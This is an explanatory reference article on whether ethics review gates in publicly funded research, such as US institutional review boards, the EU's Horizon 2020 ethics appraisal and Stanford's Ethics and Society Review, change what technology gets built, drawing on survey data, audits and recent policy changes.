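# Do ethics review gates in government-funded research change what technology gets built?

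## What an ethics review gate is and what would count as an effect

An ethics review gate is a review that a project must pass before it receives money or permission to start or continue. Governments that fund research use these reviews to protect participants and, in some fields, to limit the harm that the results could later do to other people. The best-known gate is the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human subjects in the United States. Other countries call it a research ethics committee. It is an open question whether gates change the technology that researchers build or mostly approve what they would have built anyway, partly because it is hard to decide what would count as a change.

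An ethics review is a gate if it has the power to hold a project back. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the US rules for federally supported research on people, an institutional review board (IRB) may approve a study, require modifications before approving it, or disapprove it. Researchers may not begin until their institution has certified the approval to the funding agency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the agency can also reject a proposal or negotiate an acceptable one with the applicants. The power to require modifications probably matters most for technology, because it can change a project without stopping it.

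Scientific peer review, in which experts judge whether the work is good science and worth the money, is different from ethics review, but in practice the two overlap. An IRB has to weigh a study's risks against the importance of the knowledge it may produce, which is hard to do without a view on the science. *Flying Blind*, a paper on this duty, cites interviews in which IRB members admitted that they do not assess scientific merit systematically. Stanford University separates the two kinds of review for AI proposals. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its Ethics and Society Review, a panel that sees a proposal only after the funding programme has judged its merit and decided it wants to fund it.

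Regulators of finished products act later than ethics review gates. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may go on sale, the drug exists and there are data to judge it by. Reviewers at a gate see a plan, which is easy to change, but they have only forecasts to go on. The two kinds of review overlap somewhat. According to Penn State's *Federal Laws Governing Clinical Research*, the FDA applies its own research rules to work on medical products meant for licensing. As the think tank IFP notes, even a privately funded trial therefore has to protect its subjects if the company wants FDA approval. The FDA can require this because it controls access to the market.

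Voluntary ethics advice, such as checklists and drop-in sessions, withholds nothing from researchers and reaches only those who choose it. Bernstein and colleagues argue that academic conferences that require an ethics statement with a finished paper do so too late, because researchers have long since chosen their data, models and testing methods.

### Why funders have gates

*How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history of the US rules, treats review boards as a response to the boom in medical research after the Second World War. Research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, grew from $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957.

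In a 1963 study at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York, researchers injected poor elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. According to the National Academies' *Regulatory History*, reports of scandals like this one led the US Public Health Service to adopt a policy in 1966. William Stewart, the Surgeon General, set it out in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (1966). The service would not give an institution a new, renewed or continued grant for research on people unless the institution had explained how a committee of the investigator's colleagues would review the plan first.

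Review did not by itself stop the two most notorious studies of the period. At Willowbrook, a New York state school for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis between 1956 and 1972. Starting in 1932, Public Health Service doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, followed several hundred African-American men with syphilis and left them untreated even after penicillin was discovered. The National Academies report that an ethics committee had reviewed Willowbrook and that Tuskegee had apparently been reviewed too, but both studies continued until the press exposed them.

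Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The act endorsed new regulations that barred the health department from supporting human research without IRB approval, and it set up a commission to work out the underlying principles. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report, which the department still publishes as HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, names three. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making benefits outweigh harms as much as possible. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The funding gate was thirteen years older than the Belmont Report, although people often credit the report with creating IRBs. From 1991, more than a dozen other departments and agencies adopted the health department's regulations, which are therefore called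 the Common Rule.

Funders have leverage over researchers that few others have, because they provide the money. Bernstein and colleagues observe that most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, but the people who do it often seek funding. Funders don't have this leverage over teams that can pay for their own research.

### Five levels of effect

A gate can act at any of five levels:

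1. **Paperwork:** the application, the consent form and the other documents.
2. **Conduct of the study:** how researchers treat participants, data and materials once work begins.
3. **Design of the project:** what the team builds, or which experiments it runs.
4. **Choice of projects:** which ideas anybody pursues at all.
5. **The technology the world ends up with:** what exists and is in use years later, whoever made it.

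One Stanford proposal shows how a review can affect a project's paperwork and design without much affecting the technology available. A team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them as a reason to cut teaching jobs. The team wrote a reply, which added to the paperwork, and committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present. If another company later sells a tutor for classrooms without teachers, the technology available will be much the same as it would have been without the review.

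Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) point out in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* that a consent form can contain everything the rules require while the people who sign it take in very little. A survey of 61 institutions for the Belmont commission found IRBs far more active in demanding changes than a 1969 study had, yet nearly all their changes to consent procedures concerned the forms, and the revised forms were no easier to read. Better conduct, in turn, need not change the technology's design. For example, a trial of a brain implant can gain a safer monitoring plan and still test the same implant.

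The link between a project and a technology is even less direct. Approval doesn't reliably mean that the work will happen. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) cites a follow-up of projects that one British committee approved between 1970 and 1978, in which researchers had completed 43% and abandoned 20%. When a team does change its design, this changes what technology gets built only if nobody else builds the original.

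US law also steers IRBs away from that last level. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a board weighing risks and benefits should leave out the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". An IRB may therefore be doing its job as written even if it has no influence on which technologies exist. It would be odd to fault IRBs for this, or to cite their success in protecting subjects as proof that gates steer technology.

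An ethics review gate can also change which projects researchers choose without leaving any record in the committee's files, as when a researcher drops an idea for fear of the committee.

### Two views of what gates do

Bernstein and colleagues wanted "a lever" to bring social and ethical reflection into a project early, before researchers had made the important decisions. They chose grant money because everyone who wants the grant has to take part. In a survey after the first year, 58% of the researchers who answered felt that the process had influenced the design of their project. This result is self-reported, and Bernstein's team acknowledges that it had no baseline for comparison. Coleman and Bouësseau make a more modest claim. They argue that in a country with no oversight, almost any review is likely to help, because it makes researchers write a protocol and should weed out the most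 egregious misconduct.

The rival view is that gates legitimize projects, making them more acceptable to others without changing them. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, come close to this. They write that research ethics has become, for some, a "tick box" exercise to get over on the way to the real work. Some of them have sat on committees that seemed to care more about apostrophes than about the ethical problems in the research. They suspect that applying the rules mainly protects the institution legally, and they reject the idea that a protocol must be ethical because a properly constituted committee passed it. Researchers have also already designed the project by the time the committee meets.

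The two teams partly agree. Dawson and colleagues would keep advance review and add a second review after the research ends, and they accept that outside scrutiny gives researchers a reason to write more careful protocols. Bernstein and colleagues also worry about "window dressing," but the teams disagree about its cause. Bernstein's team blames the regulatory framework that IRBs work under and hopes that a panel free of it can keep learning, while Dawson's team blames reviewing almost entirely in advance. If Dawson's team is right, a panel tied to grant money will probably develop the same problem once applicants learn what its members like to read.

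### The counterfactual problem

We can only say what a gate changed if we know what the researchers would have done without it, and hardly anyone has tried to find out. Nicholls and colleagues reviewed 198 empirical studies of ethics review published between 1979 and 2014 and found no controlled trials, randomised or otherwise, and only two longitudinal studies. About half of the studies examined committees' structures and procedures, and seven examined research participants. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that more studies of staffing and review times will not show whether subjects are better off, and calls for randomised trials or cohort studies that measure this directly.

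The US government has not done this either. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the two agencies overseeing some 2,300 IRBs had never assessed how well the reviews protect people, partly because they lacked validated measures. By June 2024 the agencies had formed a working group and were consulting experts. IRBs exist to protect research subjects, so the evidence about their effect on technology is unlikely to be any better.

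Simple before-and-after comparisons or correlations can mislead about the effects of ethics review. Coleman and Bouësseau note that harmful events may rise after a country sets up ethics committees because researchers have moved on to more serious diseases, where higher risks are justified. Nicholls and colleagues mention a finding that studies with more committee correspondence were less likely to be published. Heavy review may have kept those studies from publication, or weak studies may have drawn more correspondence. The data can also be hard to get. One group that wanted to follow up approved studies had trouble getting ethics approval, on the grounds that the trialists had not consented to anyone reading their applications.

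Researchers also adapt proposals before submitting them because they anticipate the review, so comparing the first submitted draft with the approved one misses those earlier changes. This makes approval rates nearly useless as evidence. Stanford's panel eventually supported all 41 proposals from its first year, which would happen if it approved everything automatically or if every applicant took its concerns seriously.

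The best numbers on anticipation come from a political fight, so they are an analogy only. In 2003 members of the US Congress attacked a set of NIH grants, most of them for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, later surveyed the researchers involved, and 82 of 162 replied. Half (51%) now removed "red flag" words from their applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one told her. Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. So the commonest reaction stayed at the level of paperwork, but about a quarter of the respondents changed what they studied, after a controversy that on paper had cost nobody any money. (The half who did not reply may have reacted differently.)

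Ethics review can also deter people for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Lasco, Yu and Palileo-Villanueva (2021), in *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, interviewed 40 people, most of them researchers, and heard that slow reviews led some to abandon parts of projects or whole ones. Fees fell hardest on students and independent researchers. Such obstacles favor people with time and money, whatever the risks of their work. One hospital waited so long for approval to join an international drug trial that it withdrew, because the trial had gone ahead without it and was about to close. The delay changed which projects the hospital took part in, but presumably not the world's supply of drugs.

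### A way of keeping count

A small formula helps to keep these things apart. It is this reference's own, and it is bookkeeping, with no theory behind it:

effect = r × c × (1 − d)

- *r* is the share of relevant projects that reach review.
- *c* is the share of reviewed projects whose design changes because of the review. A refusal counts as the extreme case.
- *d* is the share of those changes that displacement or non-compliance undoes. Displacement means that somebody does the refused or restricted work anyway, with other money, in another country or in another organisation.

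In an invented example, 20 of 100 relevant projects reach review (*r* = 0.2), and 10 of those 20 change their design (*c* = 0.5). Four of the 10 changes are then undone (*d* = 0.4), for example because a team ignores its conditions or a rival lab runs the original experiment. As a result, 6 of the 100 projects end differently.

Because the terms multiply, the smallest one tends to limit the result most. The result would rise from 6 to 12 if reviewers changed every project they saw, or if they reviewed twice as many projects. Perfect compliance with no displacement would raise it to 10. While only 20 projects in 100 reach review, better reviewing or enforcement cannot raise it above 20.

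The formula's main omission is deterrence. Ideas that nobody proposes are not among the 100 projects, so a gate that works mainly by scaring people off would score close to zero. A milder problem is that committee records don't show the changes researchers make before submitting, with the committee in mind. Those changes belong in *c*, so estimates based on the records will be too low. Estimates based on surveys may be too high, since researchers have reasons to be polite about a panel that has just released their funding. The formula also counts a change for the worse the same as a change for the better, and it gives every project equal weight, although one experiment with a dangerous pathogen could matter more than the other 99 combined.

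## Human-subjects review boards and what they ask researchers to change

Institutional review boards have a longer record than any other ethics review gate, so they are the obvious place to look for *c*, the share of reviewed projects whose design changes because of the review. Since 1969, researchers have surveyed boards, sent them test protocols and re-examined what they approved. The boards in these studies often asked for changes, most commonly about consent, and refused almost nothing.

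### From submission to approval

A project goes to a board only if it counts as research on human subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that means a systematic investigation, meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge, in which researchers interact with living people or use private information or biological samples that they can readily trace to a living person. Much technology research, such as designing a better battery, does neither, so it doesn't go to a board.

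Some research on people is also exempt, including anonymous surveys and brief, harmless experiments such as solving puzzles with background noise. According to GAO, federal guidance is that someone other than the investigator should decide whether a study is exempt.

If a study isn't exempt, the investigator sends the board a protocol (the detailed plan of the study), the consent form and other documents. The study can get expedited review if it poses no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine medical examination, and belongs to a category the health department has listed. The chair or another experienced member then reviews it alone and can approve it or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

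The board reviews other studies at a meeting. It has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. More than half must attend, including a non-scientist, and more than half of those present must vote for the study. National Academies staff checked 47 university websites around the start of 2003 and found that only 15% told investigators they could attend (*Selected Studies of IRB Operations*). Much of the exchange between boards and investigators therefore presumably happens in writing.

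The board must make sure that risks to subjects are as low as sound research design allows, and that they are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. It must also make sure that the researchers will select subjects fairly, obtain and document their informed consent, monitor the data for safety where appropriate, and protect privacy.

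A board has the most scope to change a study's design under its duty to minimize risk. It can tell researchers to drop needlessly risky procedures, or to rely on tests that the subjects' own doctors are already doing. Such changes usually don't affect what the study is testing, although whatever endangers the subjects of a drug or implant trial will probably endanger later patients too. None of the review criteria call for a board to consider whether a safe device should work differently.

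The board then sends the researchers its decision (approval, required modifications or disapproval) in writing. If it disapproves, it must give reasons and let them respond. University or hospital officials may still block a project the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused.

The board continues to oversee a study after approving it. Researchers must get its approval before making any later change, unless they need the change to remove an immediate hazard. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year. It may send someone to observe the research or the consent process, and it can suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. A board could in principle use these later reviews to ask for a better design once it has results to examine.

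### The long-range-effects exclusion

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, boards weighing a study's risks "should not consider" the long-range effects of applying its findings, such as the effect of the research on public policy.

In a hypothetical trial of software that infers people's moods from their voices, a board can ask whether the volunteers agreed to be recorded, who will store the recordings and whether the sessions might distress anyone. The board should not object to the study because employers might one day use the software to screen job applicants. Those applicants are not subjects of the trial, and the harm would come from using what the researchers learned.

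The exclusion is also one-sided, because the board counts the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour but doesn't count harm from applying that knowledge against the study. The board may credit the mood software with advancing psychiatry, but it has to ignore harm to the job applicants. A project with large benefits and large harms will therefore look better to an IRB than to a reviewer who counts both.

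There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The public-policy example suggests that its drafters worried about boards acting as political censors. Without the exclusion, members could refuse a study of welfare payments because they disliked the policies its findings might support. A hospital committee of five or more people also has no special skill in forecasting what an industry will do with a result. But nobody else in the process is responsible for considering these wider effects, which is why Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review.

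The approval criteria hardly mention people outside the study, even when the harm to them would be immediate. The reporting rules require a board to have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", but the board doesn't have to check for dangers to bystanders before the work starts.

### What boards asked for

Most of these figures were collected decades ago, so they are better evidence of how review boards worked then than of how they work now. The National Academies also warn that they had too little information to judge the quality of the individual studies.

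Barber and colleagues carried out the first known survey of boards in 1969, interviewing one person at each of 300 biomedical boards. About a third (34%) had apparently never modified or rejected a project. The other two thirds included any board that had modified or rejected even one project in its history, so the survey is little help in estimating how often an ordinary project changed.

Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum (1978) counted projects instead. Their survey of 61 institutions for the Belmont commission was far bigger. They drew a probability sample from more than 420 institutions and looked at research that boards had reviewed in the year to June 1975. They interviewed more than 2,000 investigators, more than 800 board members and almost 1,000 people who had taken part in studies or consented for someone else.

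Boards modified, or asked for more information about, 50% of the projects and approved 44% as submitted. Data were missing for the rest. Modification rates varied widely, with 14% of boards modifying every study they reviewed and 22% modifying no more than a third. The quality of the proposals is unlikely to explain all of this variation, so the boards' habits probably mattered too.

Review boards asked for changes to consent forms and procedures more often than to anything else. The edits did not make the forms easier to read, and the team's scores for completeness did not improve significantly. This is one of the few studies to compare anything before and after review, and it examined the item that boards worked on most. Members may have given more thought to their rarer requests about design, which nobody scored.

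Chlebowski (1984) followed one review board at a major teaching hospital for 12 months, during which it received 168 new protocols. The board approved 27.9% without comment and 64.4% with comments, deferred 7.7% and disapproved none. The vote was unanimous in 97% of cases.

The board objected to the research itself in the 13 proposals it deferred. In some cases, members thought the design was unlikely to answer the research question, which made it hard to judge whether the risks were worth taking. In others, lay members worried about how well the study protected participants, or the consent form had major problems. Researchers resubmitted 9 of the proposals, which the board then approved, and dropped the other 4. A board can therefore end a few projects by deferring them, even if it never formally refuses any.

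Boards intervened less in low-risk fields. Cleary (1987) surveyed political science departments and the boards at their universities. The departments reported 159 protocols cleared without change, 22 cleared after changes and none denied, so about 12% were changed.

None of these studies separates design changes from the rest, so none gives a value for *c*. At Chlebowski's hospital the figure could plausibly be as low as about 2%, if only the four abandoned proposals count, or as high as about 72%, if every comment and deferral led to a different design. The larger survey's emphasis on consent suggests the true figure was nearer the lower end, but that is a guess about one hospital in one year.

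Later researchers took a better approach and sorted committees' requests by type. Nicholls and colleagues list Boyce (2002), who looked at the reasons for conditional approval and deferral, and Russ and colleagues (2009), who counted objections to form separately from objections to content. Even a perfect classification of objections would not show what researchers did in response, so someone would also need to follow the projects.

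### The same protocol at different boards

Goldman and Katz (1982) sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 reviewed them. Each protocol contained serious ethical problems, flaws in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The boards' judgments varied, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but did not always identify the same deficiencies.

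The chair of one of the boards objected publicly that boards did not need more regulation to make them consistent, and that judging scientific design was not part of their job. If the chair was right about design, approving a badly designed study is not a failure, and nobody should expect boards to improve designs. The current rules at least partly conflict with this view, since they require procedures "consistent with sound research design" as a way of minimizing risk. Boards can reasonably leave design flaws that only waste money to scientific reviewers. Flaws that make the results useless fall somewhere between those and flaws that increase risk, because the subjects have then taken their risks for nothing.

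Boards beyond those 22 were also inconsistent. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, gathered evidence from 52 studies on how much time and money review takes and how it restricts the scope of research. Boards that received identical protocols sometimes asked for different, even competing, revisions, and some of their decisions departed from federal guidance. Silberman and Kahn concluded that the burden was real but that the evidence was too thin to estimate its size or to guide reform. The one exception was multi-site research, where having several local boards review the same study was likely to be burdensome.

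Contradictory revisions make it harder to measure a board's influence. If one board tells a team to add a procedure and another tells it to remove the procedure, both have changed the design and both would raise *c*, but at most one has improved the design. Some of the changes boards require may therefore be closer to random variation than to consistent guidance, and a high rate of modification does not prove that review moves projects in any particular direction.

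### Approved protocols, read a second time

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a US government committee that published its final report in 1996, reviewed a sample of 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded between fiscal years 1990 and 1993. Of these, 84 involved ionizing radiation and 41 did not. Two people read the documents for each protocol and rated the ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious).

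About two thirds of the protocols scored 1 or 2, and another 18% scored 3. The remaining 14% scored 4 or 5. These failures were all in studies that involved more than minimal risk, where review mattered most.

The committee's complaints were again mostly about consent. Some forms suggested that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was highly unlikely. Other protocols raised doubts about whether people were free to refuse, or included subjects with a limited capacity to decide. Boards spent more of their effort on consent than on anything else, yet when outsiders re-read the approved studies some years later, consent was still the problem with the worst of them. The committee's review didn't measure how bad the protocols were before the boards saw them, so the boards may have removed many other problems.

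### The case for boards

In the survey by Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum, between 96% and 99% of each group (biomedical and behavioural researchers, and board members from both fields) agreed that review had protected the rights and welfare of subjects, "at least to some extent". That wording is easy to agree with, and board members were judging their own work. The researchers' answers are stronger evidence, because many of them were critical of boards and had no obvious reason to flatter them. In biomedicine, 43% of researchers said that boards made judgments they were not qualified to make, as did 49% in the behavioural and social sciences. Boards that asked for more changes were also less popular.

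In the same survey, 69% of biomedical researchers and 55% of behavioural and social scientists thought that review had improved the quality of the science at their institution, at least to some extent. This is the survey's closest evidence on whether review affected design. It suggests that boards did more than edit forms, though the survey's summary includes no example of a design that changed.

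The radiation committee surveyed almost 1,900 patients at cancer and heart clinics. Nearly 40% had taken part in research or been invited to, and most of these felt free to decline or to leave. This is some evidence that consent was meaningful in practice, whatever the quality of the forms.

Review boards also deter researchers from proposing some studies, and this effect does not appear in the boards' records. Few researchers would now try to repeat the 1963 injections of cancer cells, because they would have to describe the injections and the missing consent to a committee that includes an outsider.

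This argument is plausible but hard to test, and it could be used to excuse any record. A test would compare research before and after review became compulsory, but the Public Health Service's 1966 policy doesn't allow a clean comparison, because 70% of the boards that Barber's team surveyed had existed before it. Deterrence also works best against abuses that everyone would recognize in a written proposal. It would do less to prevent harms that researchers haven't noticed, and it gives them no reason to think about long-range effects, since they know that the board isn't supposed to ask about them.

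### Why nobody has settled the question

GAO reported in 2023 that the two agencies overseeing review boards, the FDA and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), had still not worked out how to measure the boards' effectiveness. It noted that the department's inspector general had recommended in 1998 that the oversight agencies meet with boards to discuss performance measures, and that a presidential commission had made a similar recommendation in 2011.

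It is hard to measure how well a review board protects participants, partly because the board is only one of several safeguards. If no one gets hurt in a trial, the credit might belong to the board, the sponsor, the hospital or a careful nurse. Validated measures are also lacking, and GAO cites four systematic reviews on that point, including Abbott and Grady (2011). Nicholls and colleagues report that one conclusion of such reviews is that data on the risks participants actually experience would help. During the last revision of the Common Rule, officials discussed a central federal database of adverse events, meaning medical problems that arise during a study. Many commenters doubted that it would be a valid measure, and the final rule left it out.

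The agencies' own inspections are few and check only whether boards follow the rules. OHRP inspected an average of seven boards a year from 2010 to 2021, less than 1% of those it oversees. Experts have suggested other methods, such as outside audits of board meetings and mock protocols with known flaws. The mock protocols would repeat what Goldman and Katz did in 1982 and could show whether boards spot a bad design, which they must do before they can ask researchers to change it.

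GAO has since marked its recommendation on effectiveness as implemented and closed it. The health department had asked its advisory committee on human research for advice in 2023, and in October 2024 the agencies held a public meeting where experts discussed four ways of measuring effectiveness. GAO notes that the department "did not implement new approaches at this time", so effectiveness still hasn't been measured.

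It may be further off than before. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the Trump administration disbanded that advisory committee in spring 2025 and cut OHRP's staff to about 10, compared with about 40 at full staffing. In July 2025 the government dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, six months into her job. *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study provisions of the revised rule.

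### Changes to the process

In February 2018, NIH changed how it handles human-subjects concerns in grant applications, a change that bears on design. The scientists who judge applications can flag these concerns. Previously, NIH could not fund a flagged application until its central grants office had seen the concern resolved. Klugman, in *Insider Report*, describes a memo under which that office would no longer take part in resolving concerns. Under the memo, NIH could make the award with the concern still open, on terms that barred any human-subjects work until it was resolved. NIH replied to Klugman that it would still fund human research only with certified IRB approval, and that its program staff could still raise concerns with applicants.

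The gate therefore remained, but a second check before the award became weaker. Klugman points out that a scientific reviewer may have expertise that the local board lacks. These reviewers also see the proposal at a good time to ask for changes, because the applicants want the money and have not started work. After the award, the team has a budget and timetable built around the original design and will presumably be less willing to rethink it.

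The number of boards reviewing a given study is also falling. Since 2020 the Common Rule has generally required a single board for federally funded studies at several US sites. In June 2026 the health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, which it said would strengthen American leadership in clinical research (HHS, 2026). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the FDA plans to extend the single-board requirement to multi-site studies of the products it regulates, regardless of who funds the studies. Most of the initiative consists of proposals and pilots, and the department also plans round tables on IRB reform. The main motive is speed, and the department notes that China overtook the United States in registered clinical trials in 2024.

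Review by a single board should remove much of the burden that Silberman and Kahn found, because researchers would not face contradictory decisions from, say, 10 local boards. It also makes each decision more consequential, because it applies at every site. The boards in the Goldman and Katz experiment differed so much that a flawed design sent to many of them would probably have drawn an objection from at least one.

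Independent review boards, which are not part of any organization that conducts or sponsors research, are reviewing a growing share of studies. GAO found that they reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Some policymakers worry that boards that earn money by reviewing studies will prioritize volume, and one independent board approved a fictitious device in an undercover GAO test. The FDA found that independent boards made up less than 5% of the boards it picked for inspection, and it now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years.

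The health department also wants to reduce what boards review. An item on its autumn 2026 regulatory agenda would widen the exemptions from the Common Rule, make trivial protocol changes easier and clarify what counts as undue influence on a subject. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, attacks it as deregulation for the benefit of experimenters. בליזובסקי (2026), in *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם*, writing for an Israeli science site, is more cautious. The department says it wants to concentrate oversight on riskier research and concedes that some studies would get less. As of early October there was no text of the new exemptions, so nobody could say which studies would become exempt, and nothing in the plan implied an end to informed consent in general.

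Wider exemptions would lower *r*, the share of relevant projects that reach review. If they cover only low-risk studies, the loss to design is probably small, because boards seem to have changed little in those studies. The effect of exempting research on stored data is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that data and samples without identifying details are already outside the Common Rule, and that AI is making it easier to identify the people they came from. It also raises the question of whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers develop AI applications using identifiable private information collected for another purpose. Much of that work needs no new contact with patients, and the rule exempts the work where health privacy law covers the data.

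## Ethics conditions attached to grants: the European Union and Stanford

A funder can ask for more than an IRB can, because it can consider any effect of the research and write conditions into the grant. The European Union and Stanford University both do this. Both have scientific reviewers choose the proposals to fund, and ethics reviewers then examine those proposals before the researchers get the money.

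Stanford's ethics review is a condition on the university's own grants, not on government grants. It is worth studying alongside the EU's because it is the best-measured ethics review of AI research.

### How the EU reviewed a Horizon 2020 proposal

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, had nearly €80 billion to spend, and every proposal it considered funding had to pass an ethics review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) describes how the review worked in two of the programme's main schemes. The European Research Council (ERC) funds ambitious projects by individual investigators and their teams. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions fund researchers' training and moves between countries.

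Applicants first completed a checklist, marking the ethics issues they thought their research raised in categories such as humans, animals, personal data, work in non-EU countries, environment and safety, military use and misuse. If they marked any, they had to submit an annex on ethics. Marking an issue did not affect the proposal's scientific score.

Scientific reviewers then ranked the proposals, and only those ranked high enough for funding went on to ethics review. Success rates in these schemes were roughly 8 to 15%, so ethics experts never saw most of the checklists.

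ERC staff checked proposals first and could decide that one with no obvious ethics issues didn't need a full screening. In screening, the first stage of the ethics review, two or more outside experts read the proposal. If the issues were serious or complex, a more thorough ethics assessment followed, and the experts usually asked the applicants for more information. Research with human embryos or embryonic stem cells always went to assessment.

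The experts could clear the proposal, clear it conditionally or, very rarely, reject it. Conditional clearance came with a list of "ethics requirements". The applicants had to meet some of these before signing the grant agreement, by updating the ethics section of the project description. They met others after signing, by submitting a document due in a set month. The experts could also make a team appoint an independent ethics adviser or an advisory board, or call for an ethics check once the project was running.

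All kinds of research went through this procedure, including iBorderCtrl, a project to test automated lie detection on travellers at EU borders.

### What the experts asked for

Buljan's team analysed 8,482 proposals that the Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme selected from 2016 to 2019 and the ERC selected from 2017 to 2019. The experts cleared 4,936 of them (58%) conditionally. According to Buljan's team, the other 42% either raised no ethics issues or already dealt with them well enough.

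| | Individual fellowships | Training networks | ERC grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected proposals | 5,365 | 485 | 2,632 |
| Cleared conditionally | 3,054 (57%) | 417 (86%) | 1,465 (56%) |
| Issues applicants found in these | 4,469 | 707 | 2,826 |
| Issues experts found in these | 9,695 | 1,676 | 6,912 |
| Median requirements per proposal | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Requirements due after the grant agreement | 99.4% | 99.5% | 26.0% |

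In the conditionally cleared proposals, experts found more than twice as many issues as the applicants had listed. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, where applicants listed 1,367 issues and experts 4,576. Buljan and colleagues suggest that many of these applicants don't realise that testing a prototype, instrument or software on people raises ethics issues.

The issues that applicants in all fields missed most often concerned non-EU countries and environment, health and safety. Buljan's team describes these categories as more legal in nature and says they require different kinds of legal documents and procedures. A missing permit is a real problem, but a team can usually fix it without redesigning anything. The fact that experts noticed issues engineers had overlooked therefore doesn't by itself show that review improved the technology.

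The experts set 31,720 requirements, more than six per conditionally cleared proposal. Most concerned humans, human cells and tissues, non-EU countries, or environment, health and safety. Only about a fifth of the requirements applied to the physical sciences and engineering.

Personal data was another frequent subject. De Waele, Wizel and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals*, warn of "overkill" in this area because EU law already regulates data protection. They would move most of it from ethics review to specialists. A requirement that repeats the law changes a project only if the team would otherwise have broken the law, perhaps unknowingly.

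EU reviewers rarely asked how other people might use the results. Over the seven years of Horizon 2020, those screening Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals flagged personal data 6,748 times, misuse 195 times and dual use, meaning possible military use, 163 times. Their checklist included both misuse and dual use, but they mostly focused on the same subjects as an IRB, plus safety and foreign permits.

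The experts were seldom satisfied with applicants' own plans for handling the ethics issues they declared. Among the proposals with complete records in De Waele and colleagues' data, about 91% of those that declared an issue received conditions, compared with 44% of those that declared none. The experts may have been right to want more from these teams, but they may also have habitually attached a requirement to any issue an applicant declared.

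### Why the timing matters

More than 99% of the requirements on fellowships and training networks were due after the grant agreement. The median due date was month 3 for fellowships and month 12 for training networks, and some requirements on the networks were not due until month 48. By the time a requirement is due, the team has signed a contract based on its original plan and may have hired people and bought equipment. An expert who thought a device should work differently would want to tell the team well before month 12.

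Some deadlines are late for good reasons. A hospital's ethics committee can't approve a protocol before it is written, and a training network may not yet have recruited the doctoral students who will write it. Later requirements are still binding because they are part of the contract. But late deadlines work much better for approvals and paperwork than for design changes.

By contrast, about three quarters of the ERC's requirements fell due before the grant was signed, when researchers had been chosen but had no money yet and so had a strong reason to cooperate. The University of Bergen tells its researchers that requirements of this kind need immediate action. Applicants met them by updating the ethics section of the project description, which they could often do without changing the experiments. So although early deadlines make it easier to change a design, they don't show that any researcher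 did so.

Both schemes belonged to the same programme and followed the same general procedure, so the difference in timing looks more like an administrative choice than a necessity. Buljan and colleagues could not explain the difference and had no evidence on whether either approach worked better. Comparing the two schemes would be a natural way to look for some.

Their dataset could not have settled the question, because it was anonymized and contained no proposals. It recorded how many requirements the experts set in each category, and the researchers did not analyse the wording. A requirement to rebuild a sensor would have counted the same as a requirement to submit a copy of a consent form.

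The dataset also omits the Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals that went to full ethics assessment, including those on human embryos. These were the most serious cases, and probably the most likely to end in a changed design. The EU figures therefore can't give a value for *c*, the rate of design changes. The 58% is at best a rough ceiling on changes made in response to the experts, and it excludes any changes applicants made in advance.

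### Refusals and later checks

The experts almost never refused clearance. De Waele's team followed 14,724 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals screened between 2014 and 2020 and found one refusal. The true number may be slightly higher, because the records did not clearly identify proposals that went on to full assessment.

Researchers may have changed their plans to pass the ethics screening, so it matters whether they followed the revised plans. The experts called for an ethics check on 458 of the screened proposals (3.1%). De Waele's team could not tell how many of those checks took place or what they found, and knew of no ethics audit in these schemes during the programme.

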